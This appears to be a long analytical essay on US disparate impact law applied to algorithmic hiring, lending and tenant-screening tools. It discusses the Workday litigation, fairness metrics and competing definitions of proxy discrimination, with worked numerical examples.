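Title VII and the age and disability statutes regulate employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. But each statute defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company becomes an agent when employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job. In a 1982 case, an appeals court had held a benefits administrator liable as an agent for calculating pensions from tables that favoured men. How the administrator carried out the calculations did not affect its liability.

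Most software companies would not be agents under this theory. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet software has not helped choose anyone. But Workday's tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself.

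Workday argued that the word "agent" serves only to make employers liable for what their agents do, citing an earlier appeals court decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late. She also disagreed with it, because employers control their supervisors closely and nobody had alleged that Workday's customers had that kind of control over its tools. She asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally, and nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

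The hypothetical is less persuasive for disparate impact, where an employer's ignorance is no defence and the rejected applicants could sue the employers directly. The better argument for vendor liability there is that without it, Mobley would have had to sue scores of companies separately, and each might have rejected too few people like him to produce a statistically significant gap.

*Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the EEOC backed Mobley. Still, Lin is a trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow her. In June 2026 she extended vendor liability to California's employment discrimination law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that this law makes Workday directly liable for what it does on employers' behalf, and that it can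 apply to applicants outside California because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there.

None of this relieves employers of liability. Since October 2026, a Connecticut statute has barred employers from defending a discrimination claim by arguing that an automated tool drove the decision, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

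### One practice or thousands of decisions

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, a 2011 case about managers' discretion, women alleged that they earned less than men and won fewer promotions. The Supreme Court had accepted in 1988 that leaving decisions to managers can count as an employment practice. But it refused to let the women sue as a single class because, without evidence that the managers used their discretion in a common way, proof about one store would have revealed little about another. The Court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated.

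The Court contrasted this with an employer that gives everyone a biased test, where every applicant the test might have harmed could sue together. The question is therefore whether Workday's software is more like a test or a collection of managers.

In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin treated it as a test. The order let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim as a collective. Each member of a collective has to choose to join, whereas a class action normally covers everyone who fits its definition. Lin found that a single "unified policy" affected all the members, because Workday's AI recommendation system had assessed or filtered their applications. Anyone aged 40 or over could join if the system had handled their application since September 2020 and had not recommended them, and either the employer saw the result or the system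 rejected them automatically.

Kim and Eisler read too much into a preliminary ruling when they argue that Workday's algorithm was exactly the kind of identifiable practice missing in *Wal-Mart*. Mobley needed only substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position, while the women suing Wal-Mart had to meet the stricter standard for a class action. The ruling's only immediate effect was that other applicants would get a notice about the case, and Lin expressly left Workday free to show later that its system does not operate in a unified way.

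Workday has a reasonable case. Employers can switch its AI features on or off. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match strong, good, fair or low. That looks like a common test, although the parties still had to work out which ratings counted as a recommendation. But Mobley also alleges that another feature learns from each employer's existing workforce. If so, the same product could disadvantage older applicants at one company and not at another. Lin replied that a single policy often has uneven effects, and that plaintiffs can use statistics to prove its net effect.

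Net effects can mislead, though. Suppose two employers use the same tool, one advances 50% of its applicants and the other 10%, and neither outcome depends on age.

| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced by the first employer (50%) | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 |
| Advanced by the second employer (10%) | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| Total | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

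Older applicants had the same chance as younger ones at each company, but the combined impact ratio is 0.43 because they applied more often to the company that rejects nearly everyone. An expert can avoid mistaking this pattern for discrimination by comparing people who applied for the same job, but that requires detailed records from many employers.

### What the plaintiffs have been able to find out

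Mobley's side has had trouble getting those records. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the findings to give legal advice. Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of the customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She did order Workday to produce the demographic reports it compiles as an employer, since it uses the same tools on its own applicants.

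The plaintiffs' lawyers may share the blame. In January 2026 Lin said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A week before their motion for a class action was due, they had asked for six more months and complained that Workday's documents were late or incomplete. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) responded that their conduct raised serious doubts about whether they could represent so many people.

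The age claim also has a legal weakness, because two federal appeals courts have held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin disagreed with them in March 2026, partly because she found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive. That summer she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. A later appeal could still end the claim for everyone in the collective.

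More than 15,000 people have joined that collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break it up, which would leave its members to sue individually. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that:

- for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all;
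- two different companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them for itself;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and offered no opinion on causation;
- the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

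The missing analysis of age is the most serious of these problems because the claim is about age. In 2025 Lin expected that graduation years or work histories could often stand in for age. The comparison of employers is weaker than it looks, because most job applications fail everywhere and rejections from both kinds of employer are to be expected. The informative comparison is whether older applicants do worse, relative to younger ones, at employers that switched the features on than at those that did not. The complaint that nobody knows who was scored is awkward for Workday too, because it had acknowledged that it can see which customers enabled the features and, with a customer's consent, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match result. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

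Workday has also told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but not to a claim of disparate impact, which concerns a practice that is neutral on its face.

### Tenant scores and layoff lists

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* concerned a score that landlords bought to help choose tenants. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports that the plaintiffs alleged a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants, including low-income applicants with housing vouchers. They objected that the score relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers, through which the government pays much of the rent. SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not cover a company that only supplied scores,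 but in 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the housing claims proceed. The company settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an independent organisation had validated the score. Because the case settled, the court did not rule on whether the old score was justified.

*Does v. Meta*, from July 2026, concerns how Meta chose whom to dismiss after announcing about 8,000 layoffs. The plaintiffs, 26 anonymous employees who had all taken protected leave, allege that Meta relied partly on internal AI systems, records of keystrokes and other activity, dashboards of AI use, and rankings produced partly by algorithms. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) quotes their complaint, which alleges that someone on leave "by design" cannot accumulate many of these scores. Meta denies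 the claims and says that people made the decisions.

The mechanism is much easier to understand than anything alleged against Workday, because an employee at home with a newborn records no keystrokes at work. Identifying the practice may still be difficult, since the employees list several methods and Meta says it also used human judgment. People on leave are not a protected group under Title VII, so a disparate impact claim also has to show that the scoring disproportionately harmed a group that is protected, such as women. Eight of the 26 employees are women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave, but four are men who took parental leave. The men may have a stronger claim under the Family and Medical Leave Act, which the employees also invoke, because it protects the leave itself.

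### Is an accurate model a justified one?

If the plaintiffs in any of these cases prove a disparity, the defendant will have to justify its system, most obviously by showing that it predicts well. But accuracy justifies very little if the system predicts the wrong thing. The standard example is Optum's hospital software, which predicted costs instead of illness.

Obermeyer and his colleagues' 2019 study used records from about 6,000 Black and 44,000 white patients at a large hospital. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally accurately for both races. But because Black patients' care had cost less, they had to be sicker to reach the same score. Patients with the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for a programme of extra help. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. If equally sick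 patients had been given equal access, the Black share of those who automatically qualified would have risen from about 18% to 47%.

A test of accuracy in predicting costs would have missed all of this. It is easy to make the same mistake in hiring, where a model can accurately predict which applicants a company's recruiters would have picked without predicting who can do the job. *Albemarle* requires a link to an important element of work behaviour, and a recruiter's past preferences are not work behaviour. SafeRent's score raises a similar question. Credit history may predict whether a tenant will fall behind on debts in general, but the landlord cares whether the rent will be paid, and a voucher changes how likely that is.

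Even when a model predicts a sensible target, its accuracy can be hard to check. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees only the performance of the people it hires. If the model wrongly rejects a whole group of good applicants, the records will contain few examples that show the error.

### Equal accuracy and unequal errors

Now suppose that the target is right and the records are complete. A model can be equally accurate for two groups in two reasonable senses and still wrongly reject far more people in one of them. Four quantities explain why. For a lender that rejects everyone its model flags as a likely defaulter, they are:

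- $p$, the base rate: the share of a group's applicants who would default.
- $PPV$, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged applicants who really would default.
- $FNR$, the false negative rate: the share of would-be defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
- $FPR$, the false positive rate: the share of applicants who would repay but whom the model flags anyway.

The first three determine the fourth:

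$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

To see why, take a group of $N$ applicants. The model correctly flags $pN(1-FNR)$ defaulters. For every correct flag there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who would repay gives the formula.

Suppose the model has a $PPV$ of 0.8 and an $FNR$ of 0.2 in both groups, but the base rates are 50% and 20%.

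| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 80% |

The lender can truthfully say that 80% of its rejections are correct in either group and that it misses the same share of defaulters in each. But it is four times as likely to reject a creditworthy applicant from group A as one from group B. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5% while still catching 400 defaulters, the model could wrongly flag only 25 people in that group. About 94% of its rejections in group A would then be correct, compared with 80% in group B. The groups can match on all three measures only if their base rates are equal or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

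This conflict came to public attention through COMPAS, a score that some criminal courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had been labelled higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind the score replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims were roughly right. Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula in 2017.

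Courts do not have to pick one of these measures as the definition of fairness. Chien and colleagues warn that researchers' fairness measures often fail to match legal standards, and this case is an example. A plaintiff starts with approval rates. Here the impact ratio is 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63, so the lender would probably have to justify its model. Equal predictive value would help it do so. But the applicant from group A could still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative. The false positive rate could help her find one, because the applicants it counts, including her, are customers a lender should want.

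The base rates are also open to question. If lenders charged group A higher interest in the past, that may have caused some of its extra defaults. COMPAS's makers could count only the reoffending that the authorities recorded, and the police may record more of it in some neighbourhoods than in others. A model can match such records perfectly and still repeat their flaws.

### Does the doctrine fit algorithms?

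In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that the business necessity defence would often protect discriminatory models. An employer using an ordinary exam must find evidence that scores correlate with performance, but a model has a correlation from the start because software builds it by searching data for whatever predicts the target. If a valid correlation with a job-related outcome is enough, nearly every competently built model will pass. Pauline Kim made a similar objection in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), where she called the doctrine "a poor fit" for such systems. She thought employers should have to show more than a correlation that the software was designed to find.

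Their worry is well founded where the model's target is sound. The First Circuit upheld Boston's hair test largely because its results were correct overall. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's proposed standard, a practice need only be rational or helpful, which would make the defence almost automatic for a model that predicts anything useful. The argument is weaker where the target is doubtful, as in the hospital example. The plaintiff also has a further chance at the last step, because a defendant with a valid model can still lose if an equally valid one would produce a smaller disparity.

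Kim and Eisler disagree with the pessimists and think an algorithm is easier to test than a human manager. A manager may judge the same résumé differently before and after lunch, and nobody can rerun the manager's decision with one fact changed. An algorithm applies the same process to everyone, and an auditor can run it as often as necessary. Even language models, whose answers vary, produce stable patterns over many runs. Kim and Eisler cite an experiment in which researchers had several of these models evaluate about 361,000 résumés and found consistent racial and gender disparities. An auditor can measure a model's results without understanding how it works inside, just as they can measure a manager's results without knowing what the manager was thinking.

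The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, suggests that discrimination can be easier to detect in software than in human recruiters. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An applicant had exposed the rule by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only as the younger candidate. iTutorGroup settled for $365,000.

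That was an explicit age rule, however, and disparate impact is harder to test for. Measuring a disparity requires a realistic pool of applicants, with the differences in schooling and work history found between real groups, and access to the model as the employer used it. Kim and Eisler also expect companies to struggle to justify models that their own engineers cannot explain. That seems doubtful, because a validation study compares scores with performance and can succeed without explaining how the model produced them.

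Kim and Eisler are more convincing about why so few of these cases succeed. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own results. Mobley's case supports this explanation, since his side's expert still had no ages to analyse more than three years after he sued. But Kim and Eisler blame a lack of information rather than the law, and treat disputes over access to evidence as secondary. In Mobley's case, legal rules about privilege and control of data kept his side from getting much of the information.

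Their proposed remedies would let testers sue after sending fictitious applications, require companies to report outcomes by protected group, and give regulators a right to aggregate results. These remedies would not change the three steps of a disparate impact claim, but the last two would probably require new legislation or regulations.

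## What makes a variable a proxy

A plaintiff can win a disparate impact claim without showing that any part of a model is a proxy for race. Proxies still matter, because a lender that picks one on purpose has treated people worse on the basis of race. A variable that predicts default only because it stands in for race is also a poor justification for a disparity.

The word "proxy" has at least four meanings. One is a variable that someone chooses to exclude a group. After mid-20th-century laws barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many refused to serve mostly Black areas instead, a practice known as redlining. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, call this intentional proxy discrimination because the rule was useful to these firms as a way to exclude Black customers.

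A variable can also stand in for a protected characteristic without anyone intending it. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that supports better access for Black Americans to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which greatly increase the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have relatives with these cancers, so the model is probably using membership as a stand-in for their genes. If the insurer already knew everyone's genes, membership would add nothing to its predictions.

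Some variables correlate with a group but predict the outcome for reasons other than that correlation. Membership of the Facebook group correlates with race, but that is probably not why it predicts claims. Among Black applicants, members would still be riskier to insure than non-members. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that the insurer is probably discriminating by genetic information, not race, even if mainly Black customers pay the higher prices.

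People also use "proxy" for a combination of features that reveals the group when no single feature does. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of the language someone speaks at home, which is a much better clue to whether they are an immigrant once you know which country the home is in. Surname and address together can similarly reveal race, and auditors use them to estimate it. A model can also find combinations that nobody would spot by reading a list of its inputs. Prince and Schwarcz suggest, for example, that one might identify people with BRCA variants from where they go, what they look at online and what they buy.

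When nobody meant to discriminate, it is hard to distinguish a variable that stands in for a protected group from one that merely correlates with it, because both can produce the same disparity.

### Two towns with the same disparity

Suppose a lender operates in two towns. Each has 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and all of them apply for loans. In both towns, 80% of A and 20% of B live in the north. The lender approves everyone from the north and nobody from the south, so it approves 80% of A and 20% of B, an impact ratio of 0.25.

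In town one, repayment depends on where people live. In town two, it depends on their group.

| | Repayment rate in A | Repayment rate in B | Repayment rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town one, north | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Town one, south | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Town two, north | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Town two, south | 90% | 70% | 74% |

The overall figures for town two come from mixing the groups. In the north, 720 of the 800 members of A and 140 of the 200 members of B would repay, for a total of 860 out of 1,000. In the south, 180 members of A and 560 members of B would repay, for a total of 740.

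In town one, the lender would prefer northern applicants even if it knew everyone's group. In town two, the neighbourhood makes no difference to repayment within either group. Northerners there repay more often only because most of them belong to A, so a lender that knew everyone's group would gain nothing by also knowing their neighbourhood. The rule also misjudges many people in town two, rejecting 200 members of A who repay 90% of the time and approving 200 members of B who repay 70% of the time.

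A lender with a blind model can't tell whether it is in town two. It would find repayment rates of 86% in the north and 74% in the south, but it would find the same rates in a town where they held for each group separately. In that town, neighbourhood would predict repayment even among borrowers of the same group. To tell the two towns apart, the lender has to know which group each borrower belongs to.

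Many real variables probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Let $n$ be how much more often northerners repay than southerners in the same group, and $g$ how much more often members of A repay than members of B in the same neighbourhood. If the two effects simply add up, then

$$\text{overall gap between north and south} = n + 0.6g$$

The 0.6 is the difference between A's share of the north (80%) and its share of the south (20%). In town one, $n$ is 20 percentage points and $g$ is zero, so the gap is 20 points. In town two, $n$ is zero and $g$ is 20, so the gap is 12. If $n$ and $g$ were both 10, the gap would be 16 points, of which 10 would come from the neighbourhood itself and 6 from its link to the group. Statisticians call those 6 points omitted variable bias, because they come from leaving the group out of the calculation.

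The method fails if the neighbourhood and the group are too closely related. If all of A lived in the north and all of B in the south, repayment data could not show whether neighbourhood or group mattered, however much of it there was. Tschantz points out that when two variables carry the same information, some standard statistical methods split the credit evenly between them and others divide it almost arbitrarily. An auditor then needs outside knowledge about why people repay.

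### Competing definitions

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because it does so. The lender's rule meets both conditions in town two but only the harm condition in town one. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simpler example, in which shopping at a men's clothing store predicts car insurance claims because it reveals the customer's gender.

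According to Prince and Schwarcz, a protected characteristic can be predictive for three reasons. It may cause the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. It may reflect something hard to measure. Sex is predictive in car insurance, for example, partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Or it may reflect something easy to measure that the model hasn't received. If a job requires tall workers and the model has no data on height, it might use people's Netflix viewing to infer their sex, and their sex to infer their height.

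More data has different effects in the three situations. A model that receives applicants' heights no longer has to infer their sex. Devices that record sudden braking may eventually make sex less useful to car insurers. But no other data can replace the Huntington's gene as a predictor, so more data would only help a health insurer's model infer more accurately who has it. Prince and Schwarcz think this kind of discrimination is nearly inevitable when the law bars a firm from using a characteristic that predicts its costs in a way no other available data can.

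Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, wanted a definition that a computer could check. They search the model's code for any intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the protected characteristic and influences the final decision. A human then judges whether that use is acceptable. They measure the association between a calculation $X$ and a characteristic $Z$ as

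$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X|Z)+H(Z|X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

Here $H(X|Z)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once you know $Z$, and $H(X,Z)$ is the uncertainty about the two together. The result is 0 if $X$ and $Z$ are unrelated and 1 if each completely reveals the other. For neighbourhood and group in the example, it is 1 − (0.72 + 0.72)/1.72, or about 0.16. Influence is the probability that the decision would change if the calculation used a randomly chosen person's result instead of the applicant's own. In the example, influence is 50%.

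Both numbers are the same in the two towns, because neither depends on who repays. So an auditor using this definition cannot tell whether the neighbourhood predicts repayment for reasons unrelated to the protected trait. The result also depends heavily on the auditor's thresholds. An auditor who ignored associations below 0.2 would miss a rule with an impact ratio of 0.25.

The association has to run both ways because otherwise nearly every model would fail. A full postcode may predict race very well, but race cannot predict which of thousands of postcodes someone lives in. Datta and colleagues would test a calculation inside the model, such as whether a postcode is on the lender's approved list. Being on the list and being white predict each other if the list contains only white areas, but not if it mixes white and Black areas evenly.

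This approach can catch a case that Prince and Schwarcz's definition misses. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses postcodes to favour white applicants and hides the pattern by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Race and loan offers are no longer associated, so the offers show no disparate impact, but the code still contains the calculation that separates white postcodes from Black ones. However, an auditor needs both the code and data on people's race, and the method can miss a large number of weak proxies that have a strong influence only in combination.

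Other researchers define proxies by cause and effect. Tschantz reports that Niki Kilbertus and colleagues count a variable as a proxy if the protected characteristic may affect it and someone decides to treat it as one. A model discriminates by proxy if changing the proxy would change the model's predictions. If segregation determines where members of B can live, the neighbourhood could be a proxy in both towns.

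Tschantz objects that a useful stand-in need not be an effect of what it stands in for. An employer that wants to avoid workers with high health-care costs might ask all its staff to collect shopping carts. Willingness to do so would be a reasonable guide to future costs because health affects both, even though neither causes the other.

Tschantz does not think there is a single correct definition of "proxy". He treats correlation with the group as the bare minimum, and thinks the word fits better if the model uses the variable, if the group ends up worse off, and if the variable's link to the group is why the model uses it. If correlation were enough, a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant would count as a proxy for race, even though a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is clearly not using it as a stand-in for race.

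Tschantz is probably right that no definition suits every purpose. Prince and Schwarcz's definition is the most useful for judging whether a disparity is justified, because it is the only one of these that depends on why the variable predicts the outcome. Datta and colleagues' definition is better for searching a model for hidden redlining.

### Postcodes, years of service and college default rates

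A redlining bank's list of postcodes is a proxy under any of these definitions. The postcodes in an ordinary model are harder to classify. A home insurer may use them because some areas flood, and it would still have that reason if it knew every customer's race. A lender may use the same postcodes in a place that resembles town two. Whether a variable counts as a proxy can also depend on the population. Tschantz imagines a variable whose correlation with a protected characteristic is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. If a vendor sold a model using that variable worldwide, audits in different places could disagree about whether it is a proxy.

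Years of service correlate with age because older workers have had longer to build them up. The Supreme Court considered this correlation in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993). According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, a paper manufacturer fired its technical director, Walter Biggins, when he was 62 and apparently a few weeks short of the ten years' service that would have secured his pension. The company said he had been doing business with its competitors. A jury found that the company had discriminated by age and unlawfully interfered with his pension.

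The Supreme Court held unanimously that firing someone to stop a pension from vesting is not, by itself, age-based disparate treatment, although it violates a separate pension law. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that age and years of service are "analytically distinct", since a worker under 40 may have spent a whole career at one company while an older worker may have just arrived. The Court sent the case back because Biggins, the fired worker, had some other evidence of age discrimination.

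Prince and Schwarcz's test leads to the same conclusion about the pension. A 35-year-old with nearly ten years' service would also have been about to secure a pension, so years of service mattered to the company regardless of age. If the company had instead used them to guess who would struggle with new machinery, they would probably have been a stand-in for age. Whether a variable is a proxy therefore depends on what the decision-maker uses it to predict.

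A college's default rate is the hardest of the three to classify. The US Department of Education calculates each college's "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of default on loans associated with it. Until September 2017, the student-loan company Earnest used this rate to help decide who could refinance a loan and on what terms. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) report that the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the company on 10 July 2025. The attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that using the rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied breaking the law.

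Earnest's staff, rather than software, chose this variable and the other inputs and set their weights, allegedly without firm procedures for determining whether the inputs would predict default. The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Because the state based its case on the unequal results, it did not have to show that a college's default rate predicts whether an individual will repay, or explain why it would.

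A college's default rate could plausibly predict whether an applicant will default for at least two reasons. A weak college may leave its graduates with low earnings whatever their race, in which case the rate is predictive for reasons unrelated to race. Alternatively, students from poorer families may default more often, and colleges with many Black students may have high default rates partly because those students' families have less wealth. The rate would then partly stand in for race, and race would itself stand in for wealth. A lender could investigate by comparing borrowers of the same race from colleges with high and low default rates, and then adding data on family wealth. The rate describes an applicant's fellow students, so it may add little to the prediction if the lender already knows the applicant's own income and repayment record.

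| Question | Postcode, for race | Years of service, for age | College default rate, for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it correlate with the characteristic? | Yes, where housing is segregated | Yes | Allegedly |
| Do it and the characteristic predict each other? | Depends on how the model groups postcodes | Only roughly | Depends on how the lender groups colleges |
| Does the characteristic affect it? | Yes, through segregation | Yes, since service takes time | Possibly, by affecting where people study |
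| Is it less predictive once the characteristic is known? | Depends on the place and the purpose | No, for pension costs | Unknown |

### What the law does with the distinction

A firm that deliberately uses a proxy to exclude a group commits disparate treatment under virtually all antidiscrimination laws, according to Prince and Schwarcz. In *Hazen Paper*, O'Connor left open such a claim where an employer treats pension status as a proxy for age. An employer that targets workers close to a pension because it assumes they are old may be discriminating by age, as it "may suppose a correlation between the two factors and act accordingly". The same rule can therefore be age discrimination at one company and not at another, depending on why each adopted it.

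A variable's correlation with race does not by itself make its use a racial classification. The case usually cited for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), which concerned jury selection. Lawyers may reject some potential jurors without giving a reason, but since 1986 the Court has forbidden prosecutors to do so because of race. Hernandez, the defendant, objected when the prosecutor rejected Latino jurors who spoke Spanish. The prosecutor replied that these jurors had hesitated over whether they could rely on the official translation of Spanish testimony and disregard the original.

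Hernandez lost six to three, according to the O'Connor Institute. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, accepted that the prosecutor's reason might exclude more Latino jurors than others, but considered it race-neutral because it depended on the jurors' answers and behavior. He did not decide whether a prosecutor could reject people merely for speaking Spanish, and he thought that in some communities language might have to count as a surrogate for race. O'Connor went further in a separate opinion, arguing that a reason does not violate equal protection unless it is based on race, however closely it correlates with race.

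*Hernandez* therefore leaves some doubt about variables that match race almost perfectly. It also relies on judges to notice when a neutral reason is a pretext. Ali (2013), in *Multilingual Prospective Jurors*, argues that California courts have judged pretext arbitrarily and have been reluctant to second-guess prosecutors who object to jurors because of language.

These rules do not clearly cover the lender in town two. Its variable predicts repayment only because it stands in for the group, but the lender wants to be repaid and may not know why the variable works. If the lender did not intend to discriminate, the borrowers would need a disparate impact claim. Prince and Schwarcz, like Barocas and Selbst, expect the business necessity defence to protect the lender, and they think the borrowers would struggle to find an alternative that predicts repayment as well.

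James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich would make the defence harder to establish. As Tschantz describes their proposal, an employer would have to explain why its model is not merely using some inputs as a proxy for race. If the employer could not, a court would assume it was in effect using race. They argue that Title VII does not let employers do indirectly what they may not do directly.

Town two supports their argument. A lender that openly used group membership there would predict repayment better than one that used the neighbourhood, but would still be committing disparate treatment. It is hard to see why accuracy should excuse using the neighbourhood, which predicts less well. But the lender could meet this burden only if it had data on its borrowers' groups.

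A lender that gathers the data and discovers that it is in town two knows that the neighbourhood works only by separating A from B. If it then keeps the rule, that looks more like the deliberate use that O'Connor described. But if the law excused only lenders that didn't know, lenders would have a good reason not to check.

### Should the law ban proxies?

The Earnest settlement took a more direct approach by barring the company from using the college default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model. Similarly, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops employers and health insurers from using genetic test results and some obvious substitutes, such as family medical history. California and New York have extended their definitions of race to cover hairstyles historically associated with it.

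The case for a ban is that an antidiscrimination law achieves little if firms can get the same result in another way. Someone who can't get a job because of a genetic condition is no better off if the employer's model inferred the condition from shopping habits. Naming the obvious proxies also seems to help against human decision-makers. Prince and Schwarcz cite a review of the genetic law's first ten years, which found claims about family history and breaches of privacy, but none that an employer had acted on a test result.

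A list of forbidden variables works less well against a model, which can use variables that nobody listed. Prince and Schwarcz therefore consider allowing only variables that regulators have approved. The Affordable Care Act does this for much of health insurance, where premiums may vary only with age, smoking, location and whether the plan covers a family. A lender limited to four variables would have little use for AI, and Prince and Schwarcz doubt that such a rule would suit most lending or hiring. Even in health insurance, insurers have arguably responded by designing and marketing plans to attract healthier customers.

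A ban on every variable that correlates with race would be even less workable. Income, education, work history and address all differ between racial groups in the United States, as does almost anything else a lender might want to know. Tschantz concludes that researchers who try to eliminate proxy discrimination must either define it in an artificially narrow way or "disallow almost all classification".

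This objection is strong against a ban based on correlation and weaker against one based on Prince and Schwarcz's definition. In town one, a lender that couldn't use neighbourhood would have to predict an 80% repayment rate for everyone. The 200 members of B in the north, who repay 90% of the time, would look riskier than they are. In town two, the lender would lose only an indirect way of telling A from B, which it has no right to use.

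A variable between the two extremes does not need an outright ban. Prince and Schwarcz describe a method from the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor that removes only the part of its predictive power that comes from the group. The lender fits a model that includes each borrower's group, so that it can estimate the neighbourhood's effect separately from the group's. When the lender scores new applicants, it replaces each person's group value with the population average. The predicted repayment rate would then be 80% for everyone in town two, and would remain 90% and 70% in town one.

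The method requires data on the protected characteristic, and Prince and Schwarcz are unsure whether the law permits it. The method also does not remove disparities that have other causes. In a third town, neighbourhood and group might each add 10 points to the repayment rate, so that the rates run from 70% for members of B in the south to 90% for members of A in the north. The corrected predictions would be 85% in the north and 75% in the south. A lender with a cutoff of 80% would still approve only applicants from the north, and the impact ratio would still be 0.25.

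## Why leaving race out of a model does not remove the disparity

Separating a variable's own effect from its link to a group requires knowing who belongs to the group. Most organisations never give their models that information. Yang and Dobbie reported in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) that the predictive algorithms in common use, such as those that criminal courts consult, all leave out race. Many also leave out correlates such as education and employment.

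### The case for a blind model

A model that never receives race cannot openly classify people by it, so anyone who alleges disparate treatment has to prove it another way, for example by showing that somebody deliberately chose a proxy. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a Harvard Law Review survey of 75 state and federal bills, notes that some scholars think restrictions on inputs may be necessary to avoid "serious constitutional concerns". Withholding data also prevents crude abuses. For example, iTutorGroup's software could not have rejected women over 55 if it had not received applicants' age or sex.

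A regulator can easily verify that a model does not use race as an input by reading the list of inputs before anyone uses the model, and the company knows in advance what it has to do to comply. Checking outcomes is much harder because it requires data on race, enough applicants for a significance test, and a defensible comparison pool.

Leaving race out of a model guarantees equal scores only for people whose inputs match. Two applicants with the same income, debts and ZIP code get the same score whatever their race, which many people consider fair in itself. But those inputs may still be proxies for race, and the same values may indicate different levels of risk for different racial groups.

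### Many weak clues

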